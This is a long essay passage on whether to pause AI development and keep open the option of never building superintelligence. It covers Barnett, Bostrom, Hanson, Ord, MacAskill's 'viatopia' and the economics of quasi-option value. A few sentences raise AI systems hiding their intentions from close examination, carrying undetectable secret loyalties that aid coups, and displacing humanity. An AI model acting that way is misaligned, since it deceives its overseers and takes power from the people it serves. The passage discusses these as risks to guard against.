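Barnett argued in 2023 that any country could break a worldwide pause and become enormously rich, so only something like a world government could keep it going for more than a few decades. He compared the problem to tax havens, which persist even though governments broadly agree on stopping them. The gain from breaking an AI pause would be much larger.

He also thought that policing would have to become more intrusive over time. From one estimate of how much computation the human brain performs, he reckoned that developers should eventually be able to train human-level AI with about 10^24 arithmetic operations, which then cost around $1 million. The price of computation has halved roughly every two to three years since 1945. Even if an international ban raised the cost of making hardware by 1,000%, he argued, a decade of ordinary progress might bring it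 back down. Better algorithms would cut the cost of training further. Because these come from small experiments and published ideas, he thought the police would have to suppress what people ordinarily regard as free speech.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes limits on both computing power and algorithms, because AI would otherwise keep improving through whichever one governments left alone. It cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of progress. Supporters of the proposed treaty therefore agree with Barnett that a ban must cover research, but they disagree about whether free societies could tolerate such a ban.

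If Barnett is right, people who wanted to keep the choice about superintelligence open would lose political freedom and might not recover it when the ban ended. He points to eastern Germany, where people still vote for socialist politicians much more often than western Germans do, decades after reunification.

Stocker thinks people might have to make such irreversible choices before the reflection began. Removing the risk of nuclear war could require a world government, or one dominant state with all the nuclear weapons, and whether to create such a power is the kind of question the reflection is for. According to *Long reflection*, an encyclopedia entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, one might conclude that it makes little sense to plan for security first and reflection afterwards if cutting existential risk and keeping moral options open conflict throughout.

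One of Barnett's critics replied that people and governments would almost certainly end a pause rather than accept tyranny, so attempting a pause adds little to the risk of tyranny. This is reassuring about freedom only because the pause would fail. Another reply is that ordinary regulation could maintain a pause for some decades, because only one or a few companies can do the most advanced work at several stages of the chip supply chain. A long ban would also send money and talent elsewhere, which would slow algorithmic progress. Over centuries, an institution may depend less on force than on persuading each new generation that it is worth keeping. These replies are fairly convincing for a halt of thirty years but much weaker for Ord's thousands of years, because cheap hardware would eventually put dangerous AI within reach of small groups.

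### A pause that nobody lifts

Barnett guessed in 2023 that there was a 10% to 50% chance of legal restrictions that would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years with no fixed end date. In his account, every extension looks sensible at the time, unlike in Bostrom's picture of a swimmer who keeps losing his nerve. Regulators would want proof that a new system was safe, and Barnett doubted that developers could provide it within decades, because an AI might hide its intentions even from close examination. Meanwhile chips would keep improving, so companies could suddenly train far more powerful systems if governments lifted the restrictions. The longer the restrictions had lasted, the larger this jump would be, and the more reason officials would have to extend them.

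Past moratoria on other technologies have gone both ways, some ending quickly and others becoming law.

If waiting meant never building superintelligence, people would lose everything it could have given them. AI Impacts' *Let’s think about slowing down AI* lists the objection that people might "build powerful AI never and die when the Earth is eaten by the sun". The sun will not threaten the Earth for a very long time, so this is a weak objection to waiting a century.

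The loss need not be permanent, since a later generation could repeal the ban. But Barnett worries that after centuries under a stable regime, people would come to see stasis as natural and no longer want to repeal it. Custom could then close the option of building superintelligence, much as persuasive AI might close the option of never building it.

Bostrom describes an extreme case in which a pause lasts until ordinary consumer hardware can run superintelligence. Anyone could then build it, and no government could supervise how. The pause would have closed the option of building superintelligence carefully.

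Supporters of restrictions answer that a moratorium could become permanent rules that let developers build particular systems once they have shown them to be safe. Research would continue during the halt, much as a country can ban nuclear test explosions and still study reactors in laboratories. Such rules would give the moratorium a way to end, if someone can define what counts as showing safety. A short pause with an end date would also avoid most of the problem. But the proposed treaty's drafters think that even five years might reduce risk substantially and still not be enough.

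### Careful developers falling behind

If cautious developers stop and others do not, someone still builds superintelligence. Bostrom warns that a pause could drive the work underground or towards less scrupulous companies and less cooperative states. If governments exempted national security from the pause, the work would move from civilian companies to the military. He thinks this could lead to more effort on destructive uses, less democratic oversight, perhaps less competent alignment work, and a greater risk of AI-assisted coups.

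If cautious developers waited while a competitor built superintelligence, they would lose their influence over what kind of superintelligence exists and who controls it. The loss would be permanent if the competitor gained enough power to prevent any challenge. Otherwise, the cautious developers might catch up, as companies in this industry have often done.

Fear of falling behind could end a long reflection even if no group had yet broken the agreement to wait. Stocker argues that if people expect a large prize for the first group to explore the galaxy, some group will be tempted to go early. Each group's suspicion of the others makes waiting less valuable and breaking the agreement more attractive. The same reasoning applies to superintelligence. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reports that the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argued against a moratorium by pointing to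 Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, who has announced a roadmap towards superintelligence with over $53 billion of investment.

The paper uses game theory to question the assumption that pausing is against a state's own interest. A country that expected to lose control of what it built would have little reason to want to build it first. The objection that pausing means falling behind applies mainly to a company or country that stops alone. The tools-first order would have every capable developer stop, so developers risk falling behind if they try for that order and fail.

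### Knowledge that comes only from building

Researchers may be able to learn some things about advanced AI only once they have it. Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" when AGI first becomes available. Until then, researchers can study only weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Afterwards they can test the real system under controlled conditions, and perhaps use its abilities to speed up the work. He imagines weeks or months of very fast progress, then about a year of slower but still rapid progress, then several years at roughly the pre-AGI pace, and very slow progress after that. If he is right, ten years of waiting before AGI might teach researchers less than two years of study afterwards.

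Barnett gives an example of learning by building. Earlier writers, including Yudkowsky and Bostrom, argued from first principles that human values are too complex for people to specify to a machine without disaster. Barnett thinks GPT-4, released in 2023, showed that this problem is relatively easy, because the system understood and acted on most of the nuances of human morality about as well as an ordinary adult. Without GPT-4, people might have argued about the question for decades. The example is only partly convincing, because a system can understand what people value without caring about it. Barnett also concedes that the worry about AI deceiving its makers is theoretically sound.

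Waiting usually only delays what people would learn by building superintelligence, since those who build it later can learn the same things. The loss becomes permanent for anyone who must decide without that knowledge, such as a generation that bans superintelligence forever because it wrongly believes that alignment is impossible.

AI Impacts lists an argument that developers should get as close to dangerous AI as possible, then stop and do the safety work. This plan assumes that developers can tell how close they are. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues that the field has no reliable way to predict when dangerous capabilities will appear, so it recommends conservative limits. Getting that close would also make a decision never to build superintelligence harder to enforce.

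*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* allows for two opposing effects of better models. They make existing systems more dangerous to live with, which favours pausing early, but they can also make safety research more productive, which favours pausing late. Which effect is larger is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between stages of development.

### Delaying the industrial revolution

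Barnett has also objected to delay more generally. In an online exchange, a supporter of delay argued that people should take longer to think because AI will probably change the world irreversibly and they are still learning about it. This person thought that raising the chance of an excellent future rather than a mediocre one by two percentage points mattered far more than reaching it ten years sooner. Barnett answered that every action is irreversible in some sense and that large changes are usually harder to reverse than small ones, so the argument would become a general rule to delay large changes. He asked whether it would have been good to delay the industrial revolution to preserve option value, and thought the rule would have held up social, material and moral progress of all kinds.

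The supporter replied that people in the eighteenth century could not have made much use of the extra time. If they could have, delay might have been right, and hindsight is a poor guide to how cautious they should have been. This reply again relies on the condition that waiting has option value only if people learn something that could change their decision.

The two cases also differ in size and reversibility. Industrialisation spread from place to place over generations, and countries that industrialised later could see what had gone wrong elsewhere. People could correct much of the harm afterwards, such as dangerous factories and dirty air. If a misaligned superintelligence killed everyone, nobody would be left to correct anything. A rule could therefore recommend delaying superintelligence but not steam engines without contradicting itself.

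Still, Barnett's objection defeats the simplest argument for delay, which is that people should wait before taking a step because it is irreversible. The gradual spread of industry also let people in regions that had not yet industrialized see what they were missing. Under a worldwide halt, no country would go ahead, so people might never see what they were missing.

### Hanson's attack and Ord's answer

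In a 2021 post called *Long reflection is crazy bad idea*, Robin Hanson argued against the long reflection itself. He noted that many people's small choices, when they push in the same direction, can add up within a few decades to changes so deep that nobody could reverse them without enormous sacrifice. Stopping such changes for centuries would take much stronger and more intrusive coordination than preventing a few exceptional dangers such as nuclear war or asteroids, enough in his view to deserve the name "world government". He expected people to get used to a static world devoted to discussing values, and many to come to think it ideal. If ending the regime required a strong consensus, a small group could veto every proposal to end it, and it might continue forever.

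Ord rejects this blanket ban in the discussion under *The Long (Self-)Correction*. He would delay only radical steps, and people could take each one as soon as they had assessed it and found it worthwhile, without waiting for the whole reflection to end. This also weakens the worry about a veto, because ending the regime would not require a single vote. Ord had already taken a similar position in *The Precipice*, in a passage that Hanson quotes. He wrote that a politically uniform world state could lock in bad values, and guessed that humanity would do better with the minimum of binding rules needed to stop one or two countries from endangering everyone.

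Ord's reply answers the main criticism. A ban on a few extreme projects resembles the rules against exceptional dangers that Hanson himself considers much less demanding, and Hanson allows that people might slow change in a few areas for a limited time. But Ord's reply may understate how many steps count as radical. The same passage of *The Precipice* includes genetic improvement of human biology among the steps that call for great care. Millions of patients and parents could make that choice for themselves, so restricting it would be very different from restricting a few laboratories. A participant in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* thinks it unrealistic to fund Alzheimer's research while forbidding, for thousands of years, any treatment that extends life beyond 120.

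Enforcing a pause could also affect technologies that nobody meant to ban. *AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that most supporters of a pause want to limit the supply of AI chips, which companies also need to train advanced robots. Robotics would suffer less than language models because it is limited more by data than by computing power, but general-purpose robots would still become more expensive.

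If ordinary change goes on, as Ord wants, values and institutions will drift for thousands of years in ways that are very hard to reverse. Ord can accept this because he sees the messy process of history as the reflection itself. But it is a problem for anyone who wants waiting to preserve all of today's options.

### How to compare closed options

Comparing the tools-first order with the aligned-AI-first order requires asking how valuable each option is, how likely people are to lose it and whether they could get it back. If the tools-first order closes six options and the aligned-AI-first order closes one, the second is not necessarily better, because anyone can lengthen a list of closed options by dividing a loss into parts. For example, "people die" could become separate entries for cancer, heart disease and old age, and "never build" could become one for each kind of superintelligence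 that people might have rejected.

Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance that people would decide after long reflection never to build superintelligence, and that this would then be 80 points better than building it on a 100-point scale. Keeping that choice open is worth 8 points. If a halt has a one-in-four chance of lasting until they decide, attempting it preserves 2 of those points. If the attempt also brings a 3% chance of a permanent tyranny 90 points worse than the alternative, the expected loss is 2.7 points, which is more than the attempt preserves. If the halt's chance of lasting rises to 40%, the attempt preserves 3.2 points and has a net benefit. This calculation leaves out what people might learn about safety during the halt, so it cannot show whether they should wait, but it does show that moderate changes in the estimates matter more than the number of options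 on each side.

An attempt to halt AI development can also do harm even if it fails. People whose warnings are ignored may be discredited if no disaster follows. Bostrom lists this among the dangers, along with the possibility that pressing for a pause alerts governments to how important AI is and intensifies their competition. The option of never building superintelligence, by contrast, stays open only if the halt succeeds.

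People also disagree about what is valuable. In *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, one participant would rather risk an eternal reflection than let AGI destroy humanity or let economic pressure reshape emulated minds until nothing of human values remained. Another, apparently Hanson, prefers an unrestrained "age of em", a society of emulated human brains, to an eternal reflection. They could agree on every probability and still rank the two orders differently. Barnett argues elsewhere that AI systems that displaced humanity might go on to build a flourishing civilisation, so the displacement would be terrible for the people alive at the time but not necessarily for the universe. A critic replied that humans can judge what is valuable only by their own values, which AI systems would probably not share.

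Whether people could recover an option is partly a matter of degree. One participant in the same discussion would allow changes that are extremely hard to reverse and forbid only those that nobody could reverse even in principle. The reply was that if there is no limit on how hard reversal can be, perhaps only total extinction is irreversible. Counting only extinction would ignore a tyranny that lasted ten thousand years, but forbidding every change that is hard to reverse would rule out changes that happen throughout ordinary history. It is more useful to ask whether the people who inherit a mistake would have the means and the freedom to correct it. Extinction would leave nobody to do so, the subjects of a stable tyranny might have the means but not the freedom, and people who had only delayed building superintelligence would usually have both.

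The length of the wait affects all of these estimates. A five-year halt would lead to many deaths, but it would need little new power to enforce, and most people who began it would be there to end it. A thousand-year halt would give people much more time to learn, but it would also leave more time for other catastrophes, and people who had never lived without the halt would decide whether to end it.

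## Viatopia and the aim of keeping good futures reachable

MacAskill wants to protect humanity's chance of reaching an excellent future, and he values open options because they help society steer towards one. On this view, the option of never building superintelligence is one among many, and people could reasonably give it up if doing so improved their overall prospects.

In his 2026 essay for Forethought, he compares viatopia to a waystation. He argues that people can work out what would put humanity in a good position without knowing what the best future looks like. In the same way, a teenager who doesn't know what to do with her life can see that a good education will help, and adventurers lost in the wilderness can climb to higher ground and look around.

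He also posted the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, under the title *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (2026), with a footnote that makes the definition exact. A best feasible outcome is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, judged from today. If V is the value of such an outcome, a society is a viatopia when

expected value of its future ≥ 0.5 × V.

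If extinction has a value of zero, a society with a 60% chance of a best feasible outcome and a 40% chance of extinction has an expected value of 0.6 V and qualifies. A society with a 10% chance of a best feasible outcome and a 90% chance of a future worth 0.4 V is certain to survive, but its expected value is 0.46 V and it does not qualify. The definition therefore allows a substantial risk of extinction, even though MacAskill separately lists very low catastrophic risk among the things a good society needs. When he explained the idea to 80,000 Hours in February 2026, he instead described a society on track for a future at least 90% as good as it could be. A society certain to end up at 0.6 V would meet the footnote's definition but not this one.

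The probabilities are those a highly intelligent, well-informed observer would assign, so people could live in a viatopia without knowing it. An outcome is a society's whole history, so someone can hold that a good end reached by a bad process, such as a benevolent dictator's seizure of power, is not a near-best outcome.

By MacAskill's own estimates, the present world falls far short of viatopia. In a passage Dai quotes from Forethought's work, MacAskill raises his estimate of the future's expected value, given survival, from under 1% of what it might be to between 5% and 10%. If he uses roughly the same benchmark for viatopia, society would have to improve its prospects at least fivefold to become one.

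### Between utopia and piecemeal repair

MacAskill contrasts viatopia with two other approaches. Utopians decide what an ideal society looks like and aim straight for it. He thinks their record is poor, because many of the ideal societies described since Plato's *Republic* now look dystopian, and he expects later generations to find today's designs just as abhorrent. Protopians, a name from the futurist Kevin Kelly, reject any large picture of where society should go and solve the most urgent problems one at a time. Karl Popper had earlier called this piecemeal engineering. MacAskill sees much to like in it, but he expects the transition to superintelligence to bring many huge problems at once, which protopians have no way to rank.

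A commenter called Simon asked MacAskill where the protopian and the viatopian would act differently, since both want health, wealth and safety. MacAskill answered this most clearly in the interview. A protopian sees people dying of diseases that advanced AI might cure, and may conclude that humanity should develop it as fast as possible. A viatopian would accept slower cures to lower the chance of locking in a terrible future. A utopian might build an AI that pursues a favourite moral theory and hand the world over to it, which MacAskill thinks would be very bad.

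Rob Wiblin, his interviewer, objected that an AI that might kill everyone soon is also a near-term problem, so a protopian could go slowly too. MacAskill replied that such a risk is harder to evaluate than present deaths, and that a protopian has no grounds for calling one much more important than the other. The reply is only partly convincing, because a careful protopian can multiply the probability of a disaster by the number of deaths it would cause. But she has no reason to worry about losing futures that nobody has yet imagined.

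### What any society would want

The philosopher John Rawls used the term primary goods for things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health, freedom of thought and material wealth. MacAskill proposes societal primary goods, which would benefit a society whatever future its members were aiming for. His examples are material abundance, scientific knowledge and technological capability, the ability to coordinate to avoid war, the ability to gain from trade, and very low levels of catastrophic risk.

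He adds a list, which he calls provisional, of conditions that would help a society steer. Such a society would keep a wide variety of futures possible. Its people would be able and motivated to reflect on their values, and better arguments would win out over time in their collective deliberation. Its decision-making would help people get what they value, and its structures would be stable enough that nobody could easily overturn them.

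Some of these goods are less neutral than they look. A community that wants a simple agrarian life has little use for great technological capability. Such capability also makes a permanent ban on superintelligence harder to enforce, because a society that can manufacture almost anything cheaply can probably manufacture superintelligence cheaply too.

Dai doubts the conditions about reflection and deliberation. People disagree strongly about which arguments are better, he writes, and most lack both the raw cognitive capacity and a reasonable philosophical tradition for reflecting well. He thinks a solution would take a breakthrough in metaphilosophy, the study of how philosophy should work, convincing enough that everybody ended up accepting it. This objection applies equally to the long reflection, but it is a particular problem for MacAskill because a footnote to his essay suggests that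 reflection might not take long in calendar time once superintelligence supplies abundant thinking. Dai expects AI to be unusually bad at philosophy and long-range strategy, because developers train AI on massive amounts of data or on fast, cheap feedback, and both are scarce in these fields. If he is right, AI could produce plausible arguments much faster than sound ones, and a short reflection with its help might be worse than none.

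### Four ways to keep options open

MacAskill's most concrete proposals came five months before the essay, in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025). Part of it covers ways to delay events that could force civilisation onto a single path. He warns that he has not vetted the ideas deeply and expects many to be misguided or even harmful.

The most familiar proposal is to prevent autocracy after AGI. A ruler whom nobody can remove can block any future they dislike. MacAskill cites Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar's analysis of how AI could make coups easier. AI systems might be loyal to one leader instead of an institution, they might have secret loyalties that nobody can detect, or a small group might have sole access to AI that excels at strategy, cyber-warfare or weapons development. Governments could require AI to follow the law, limit even senior executives'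 access to it, and buy military AI from several suppliers.

Other measures against autocracy are hard to reconcile with the choice of "never". MacAskill suggests giving citizens superintelligent advisers to help them keep power widely distributed, which assumes that somebody has built superintelligence. He also suggests speeding up AI development in democracies so that autocracies do not come to dominate. He admits that some of these actions could feed an international arms race, and a faster race would bring superintelligence closer.

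Space governance would keep other futures reachable. The sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth. A country or company with a temporary technological lead could claim resources in the solar system, outgrow everyone else and make its lead permanent without fighting. Almost all the resources that anyone will ever use lie beyond the solar system, so whoever divides them up could shape the very distant future. MacAskill would delay large-scale extraction and settlement by treaty, by shared norms, or by agreements that take effect only at some threshold, such as when the space economy reaches 1% of the size of the Earth's. He and Moorhouse also suggest limiting travel beyond the solar system, which lawmakers could do by adding a clause to any new space law. MacAskill expects little resistance to such a clause, presumably because few governments think the subject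 urgent.

Of the four proposals, a rule against claiming the stars interferes least with the choice never to build superintelligence. The rule is just as useful in a world without superintelligence. It is also the easiest of the four to ignore for a government that has superintelligence and wants the resources.

MacAskill would also make new commitments explicitly temporary. Major laws and institutions would expire after, say, 20 years unless people reauthorised them. Because AI might make society change much faster, the term could be measured in computation done instead of years. Thomas Jefferson argued in a letter to James Madison that every law naturally expires after 19 years, and that enforcing it for longer "is an act of force and not of right". More recently, governments founded Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites, under interim agreements. They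 began negotiating permanent ones after five years and brought these into force four years later. MacAskill says the temporary terms helped to bring in countries other than the United States. He would also set temporary rules for AI rights, space resources and perhaps the governance of any project to build AGI.

Such a clause keeps futures reachable by letting people who know more refuse to renew a mistake, but Intelsat is weak evidence that it would work for AGI. Running a satellite network did not enable Intelsat's operators to ignore their partners when the interim terms ran out. A project that controlled advanced AI might be able to ignore its partners, so the clause protects later choices only if someone outside the project can enforce it.

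The broadest proposal is to slow the intelligence explosion, the period of very rapid progress that may follow once AI takes over AI research. A slowdown would delay many decisions at once. MacAskill warns that the United States and China would each be tempted to speed up secretly, and that governments would struggle to police software improvements. But he thinks the leaders of both countries would dislike an economy that doubled every six months, since they could lose power, and that each would soon find out if the other cheated.

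His suggestions include mandatory safety tests for AI used in AI development, annual limits on new chips or power stations, and a rule that keeps humans involved in the research. He also suggests that one country or coalition hold a lead large enough to let it slow down, though he admits this raises the risk of autocracy. In interview highlights that Wiblin published, MacAskill argues that a coalition of democracies would be safer than one country, because five democracies are unlikely to all turn authoritarian. If each had an independent 30% chance of doing so, the chance of all five doing so would be about 0.2%. But the chances would not be independent, since the same technology would put pressure on all five.

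MacAskill favors slowing the explosion, but in the 80,000 Hours interview he opposes a halt to new training runs today. Like Bostrom, he fears that a halt would help less scrupulous companies and, like Barnett, that progress would leap ahead once it ended. He would rather pause just before the most dangerous systems arrive, when researchers could learn the most from the systems they had. Dai asks why there should be only one pause. He argues that an early pause could set a precedent and give people time to make AI better at philosophy before they come to depend on it, and that without one humanity permanently gives up chances to improve the future that exist only early in the transition. Both want to keep options open, but they disagree about which ones would otherwise disappear first.

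### A viatopia without the choice of "never"

MacAskill presents viatopia as a good society after superintelligence, whereas Ord pictures the long reflection coming before it. The definition of viatopia does not mention superintelligence, so a society that had not built it could qualify if its prospects were good enough, but so could one that had built it and could no longer choose otherwise.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that only a world without superintelligence can lead to a near-best future, in which case a society that has already built it is worth nothing. Otherwise, that society has an expected value of 0.7 V. Its overall expected value is then 0.63 V, well above the threshold. Losing the option of never building superintelligence would disqualify this society only if the 10% chance were instead above about 29%. Closing options doesn't make the test easier to pass, because MacAskill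 judges the best feasible outcome from today.

Conversely, a society might keep the option of "never" fully open while facing a 60% chance of destroying itself in a war before it decided. Its score could not exceed 0.4 V, so it would not be a viatopia. Preserving "never" is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for what MacAskill wants. The option still counts in the calculation, and anyone who thinks superintelligence is very likely a mistake should give it a great deal of weight.

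The definition allows a stricter view, because an outcome includes how people reached it. Someone might hold that building superintelligence without the world's consent spoils every future that follows. On that view, no society could become a viatopia after a few companies had built it without that consent.

The route to a near-best future that MacAskill finds most promising also fits poorly with never building superintelligence. He doubts that most people will converge on the right moral view, and hopes that groups with different values can trade. One group might look after the Earth and its surroundings while another, which wants as many happy lives as possible, settles distant star systems. Both could get nearly everything they want. He mentions Robert Nozick's similar idea of a "meta-utopia", where many communities pursue their own ideals and people may leave as they wish. A group that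 wants a world without superintelligence is harder to satisfy. It could have a region where nobody used superintelligence, but only as long as those who controlled the superintelligence outside allowed it.

Tristan Katz, commenting on the forum version, thinks MacAskill should put delay first. He compares the essay to writing about a good nuclear future just before the bomb was developed, without saying that it would be best to wait until people were sure of avoiding catastrophe. Jonas Hallgren replies that the calculation changes if nobody can stop the technology, and that people act more readily on a positive goal than on a prohibition. Much depends on whether a halt is possible. Ord thinks a ban on superintelligence is possible, according to the summary of a July 2026 interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*. MacAskill thinks advocates would achieve more by pressing for less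 demanding measures, such as a law making companies publish what their AI is meant to do and prove that it complies.

### Stability against open options

Two of MacAskill's conditions for a viatopia conflict. It should keep a wide variety of futures possible, but nobody should be able to overturn its structures easily. To protect free debate and shared power for a long time, a society has to close the option of abolishing them.

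He partly addresses this with the example of the American Constitutional Convention, whose delegates mostly agreed on procedures for settling later questions. He contrasts this with giving absolute power to one family, which would have left much less room for change. People can lock in a method without locking in an answer. The distinction is useful, but methods are rarely neutral. The same delegates barred Congress from banning the import of enslaved people before 1808, and barred amending that provision before then. A procedure reflects the interests of the people who write it, and making it stable also preserves their mistakes.

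Temporary commitments illustrate the conflict. Suppose a society must renew its ban on autocracy every 20 years, and each renewal has a 95% chance of success. The ban has about a 60% chance of surviving 200 years and about an 8% chance of surviving a thousand. A permanent ban avoids this decay but takes away later generations' right to refuse, which temporary commitments were meant to protect. The same arithmetic applies to a moratorium on superintelligence. An expiry date guards against a pause that nobody lifts, but superintelligence then stays unbuilt only if every generation decides against building it.

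Keeping options open also keeps bad ones open. One reader of Forethought's newsletter suggested a viatopia "all the way down", in which society never gives a final answer to how it should live and always remains able to change course. No generation could then permanently settle on its own narrow ideal by mistaking it for the best possible future. But such a society could always become a tyranny. If the chance of an irreversible tyranny were 0.1% each year, the chance of one arising within a thousand years would be about 63%.

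The sensible response is to give options different weights, keeping open those that might lead to excellent futures and closing those that lead to disaster. MacAskill clearly intends this, since he wants society to steer away from dystopias. But weighting options requires some view of which futures are bad, and viatopia was supposed to let people put off most of that judgement. Nearly everyone would agree to close off extinction and slavery, but they would agree much less about a permanent theocracy, which some believers might consider the best future available, or about a world that had renounced superintelligence for good. How well a viatopia protected the option of never building superintelligence would depend on how the people setting the weights regarded it.

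### Whether the idea can guide action

Wiblin asked whether viatopia was slightly vacuous, since it seems to say only that people should get into a position to reach a good future. MacAskill accepted that it is "not the most substantive thing" and described it as a framework for organising thought. On the forum, David Mathers asked why people who are bad at describing utopia should be any better at describing viatopia.

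The best answer is that people with very different long-term goals can need the same early steps. Someone who wants a galaxy full of happy lives and someone who wants to preserve the Earth's wildlife both need to avoid nuclear war this century. The idea helps much less when different goals require different early steps, and that may happen almost immediately with the choice of whether to build superintelligence.

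MacAskill presents the essay as the first in a series and leaves the details of viatopia to later essays. In the interview he gave some of these details, mainly as questions about how widely society should distribute power, which beings should have it, when society should make its largest decisions and by what procedure. He puts more weight on the questions than on his current answers. He says many people who worry about existential risk want power concentrated, because one strong actor could stop everyone else from building dangerous weapons or AI. But he wants it spread out, because any single ruler would probably have the wrong moral views even after reflection, and because powerful people stop hearing objections. Both sides could say they were aiming for viatopia. They disagree about how likely a catastrophe is and how badly a ruler would behave, and the concept of viatopia can't settle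 either question.

Charbel Raphael would combine the approaches, with small experimental societies, a budget for urgent problems, and viatopia as a shared culture that motivates people without fixing a destination. He thinks creating the shared culture is the hard part, because common values usually emerge from history rather than design. A reader of the newsletter called it utopian to expect that "we" could reach a useful consensus at all.

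Simon argued that people may not need a new idea, because well-regulated markets could already be a viatopia. Governments would ensure there was more than one superintelligence, so that no owner had a monopoly, and would tax activities that harm others by the amount of the harm. He wrote that the fundamental theorems of welfare economics suggest that markets without failures maximise social welfare.

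Ord replied that this is a common misreading. The first theorem shows only that such markets reach a Pareto-efficient outcome, where nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. An outcome that is wonderful for one person and miserable for eight billion can be Pareto-efficient. The second theorem shows that markets can reach any efficient outcome, including the best one, if governments first redistribute wealth, and most of the benefit may come from the redistribution. Simon agreed that redistribution matters, but still thought that existing political institutions might cope as the economy grew.

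Simon's suggestion is a reasonable starting point for dividing wealth after superintelligence, but it does little to keep options open. People who do not yet exist cannot bid for the futures they would prefer. No company can sell the choice of never building superintelligence, since everyone would benefit whether or not they paid. The plan also requires several superintelligences, so it could begin only after that choice was gone.

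## What theorems about irreversible choices show

In 1974, economists studying decisions about wild land and motorways proved that someone who expects to learn more has an extra reason to delay an irreversible step. Two philosophers have since proved a similar result for people who are unsure of their own values. Both results depend on assumptions that only partly hold for superintelligence.

### Quasi-option value

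Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a natural area when its future value is uncertain and nobody can restore it. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, examined a ring road around Paris that would run through public forests, and found that a planner who replaces uncertain outcomes with their average takes irreversible steps too often, even if the planner is indifferent to risk.

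Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives a short derivation with two periods. In the first, a planner either preserves a tract of land or develops it for good. At the start of the second, the planner learns how much the land will be worth in each condition. If it is still wild, the planner can then choose the better use. Let P be the second-period benefit of preserved land and D that of developed land. A planner who expects to learn can count on the average of whichever turns out better, written E[max(P, D)]. A planner who ignores the prospect of learning counts only on the better of the two averages. Quasi-option value is the difference:

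quasi-option value = E[max(P, D)] − max(E[P], E[D])

The value of being able to choose after learning, rather than committing beforehand, cannot be negative. In every possible future, choosing after learning brings at least as much as sticking to an earlier choice, so the average is at least as high too. The proof assumes nothing about risk aversion. An older concept of option value in environmental economics does depend on risk aversion and can be positive or negative.

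Suppose, with invented numbers, that a preserved forest will turn out to be worth either 100 or nothing in the second period, with equal chances, and that developed land will certainly be worth 60. A planner who ignores learning compares the averages, 50 and 60, and expects 60 from the second period. A planner who expects to learn the forest's value before then can preserve it for now and expect 80, the average of 100 and 60. The difference of 20 is the quasi-option value. If developing early brings an extra 10 in the first period, the planner who ignores learning develops at once and the other waits. If it brings an extra 25, both develop at once.

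A positive quasi-option value therefore does not prove that people should wait. With the extra 25, the planner develops immediately regardless of what could be learned, so the information is worth nothing, yet the formula still gives 20. Fisher calls quasi-option value a conditional value of information because it measures what learning is worth to a planner who has not yet developed the land. Hanemann (1989) showed in *Information and the concept of option value* that this differs from the value of information in the decision as a whole. Similarly, someone could agree that waiting would teach humanity a lot about superintelligence and still think that building early was worth more.

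### Learning and mere postponement

The OECD notes that cost-benefit analysis has to allow for quasi-option value only when uncertainty, an irreversible step and a chance to learn more occur together. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck reached a similar result for business investment in a 1994 book. In their example, a firm is deciding whether to build a factory when the price of its product will either rise or fall next year and then stay there. If the firm builds now, it cannot recover the cost. If it waits, it sees the new price and builds only if the factory would be profitable. The option to postpone is worth the difference in value between the two plans.

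Fisher argued that Dixit and Pindyck's option value is the same as quasi-option value, because the option to postpone is valuable only if the firm learns by waiting, and the information is valuable only if the firm can still postpone. *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent* rejects his proof. It divides Dixit and Pindyck's value into the quasi-option value and the value that postponing has even when nothing is uncertain, as when a firm knows that its price will rise and does better to build next year.

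The correction matters for superintelligence. Bostrom's heart patient, who waits for a more skilful surgeon, already knows that he wants the operation and gains only from postponing it. Similarly, people who expect alignment methods to improve steadily have a reason to delay building superintelligence, but that expectation gives them no reason to keep open the option of never building it. Only the part of the value of waiting that comes from learning gives them a reason to keep that option open.

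### When the prospect of learning calls for less caution

Arrow and Fisher's result holds when the choice is all or nothing. Larry Epstein's 1980 theorem covers the case where people can also choose how much to develop, and *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) restates it. Let x be the size of the first-period step, and let J be the highest expected second-period payoff the planner can get, given x and the planner's beliefs after learning. If the slope of J with respect to x is a concave function of those beliefs, the prospect of better information makes the best first step smaller or leaves it unchanged. If the slope is convex, the best first step becomes larger or stays the same. This is because better information spreads the planner's possible later beliefs more widely around today's, which lowers the average of a concave function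 and raises the average of a convex one.

Epstein's example of a failure concerns savings. Someone divides her wealth among three periods. Savings from the first period earn a fixed return, and savings from the second earn an uncertain one, which she learns about before deciding how much to save in the second. Saving more at the start keeps more options open. The prospect of learning makes her save more at the start if she is fairly willing to move consumption from one period to another, but less if she strongly prefers smooth consumption. In the second case, she knows the information will help her manage the later periods better, and she consumes some of that gain early.

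Narain and colleagues regard this as a special case, since most analyses simply add up benefits over time. In their simulations the failure arose only when the person was reluctant to shift consumption between periods, whatever her attitude to risk. Fisher is defending a result he helped to discover, but *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2005) still lists this reluctance as a cause of failure. The case may be less unusual for humanity than for an investor. Someone who thinks that no generation should sacrifice much for the others has roughly the preferences of Epstein's cautious saver. If this person learned that people in 300 years would understand superintelligence far better, they might reasonably let the present generation take some of the benefits of AI sooner.

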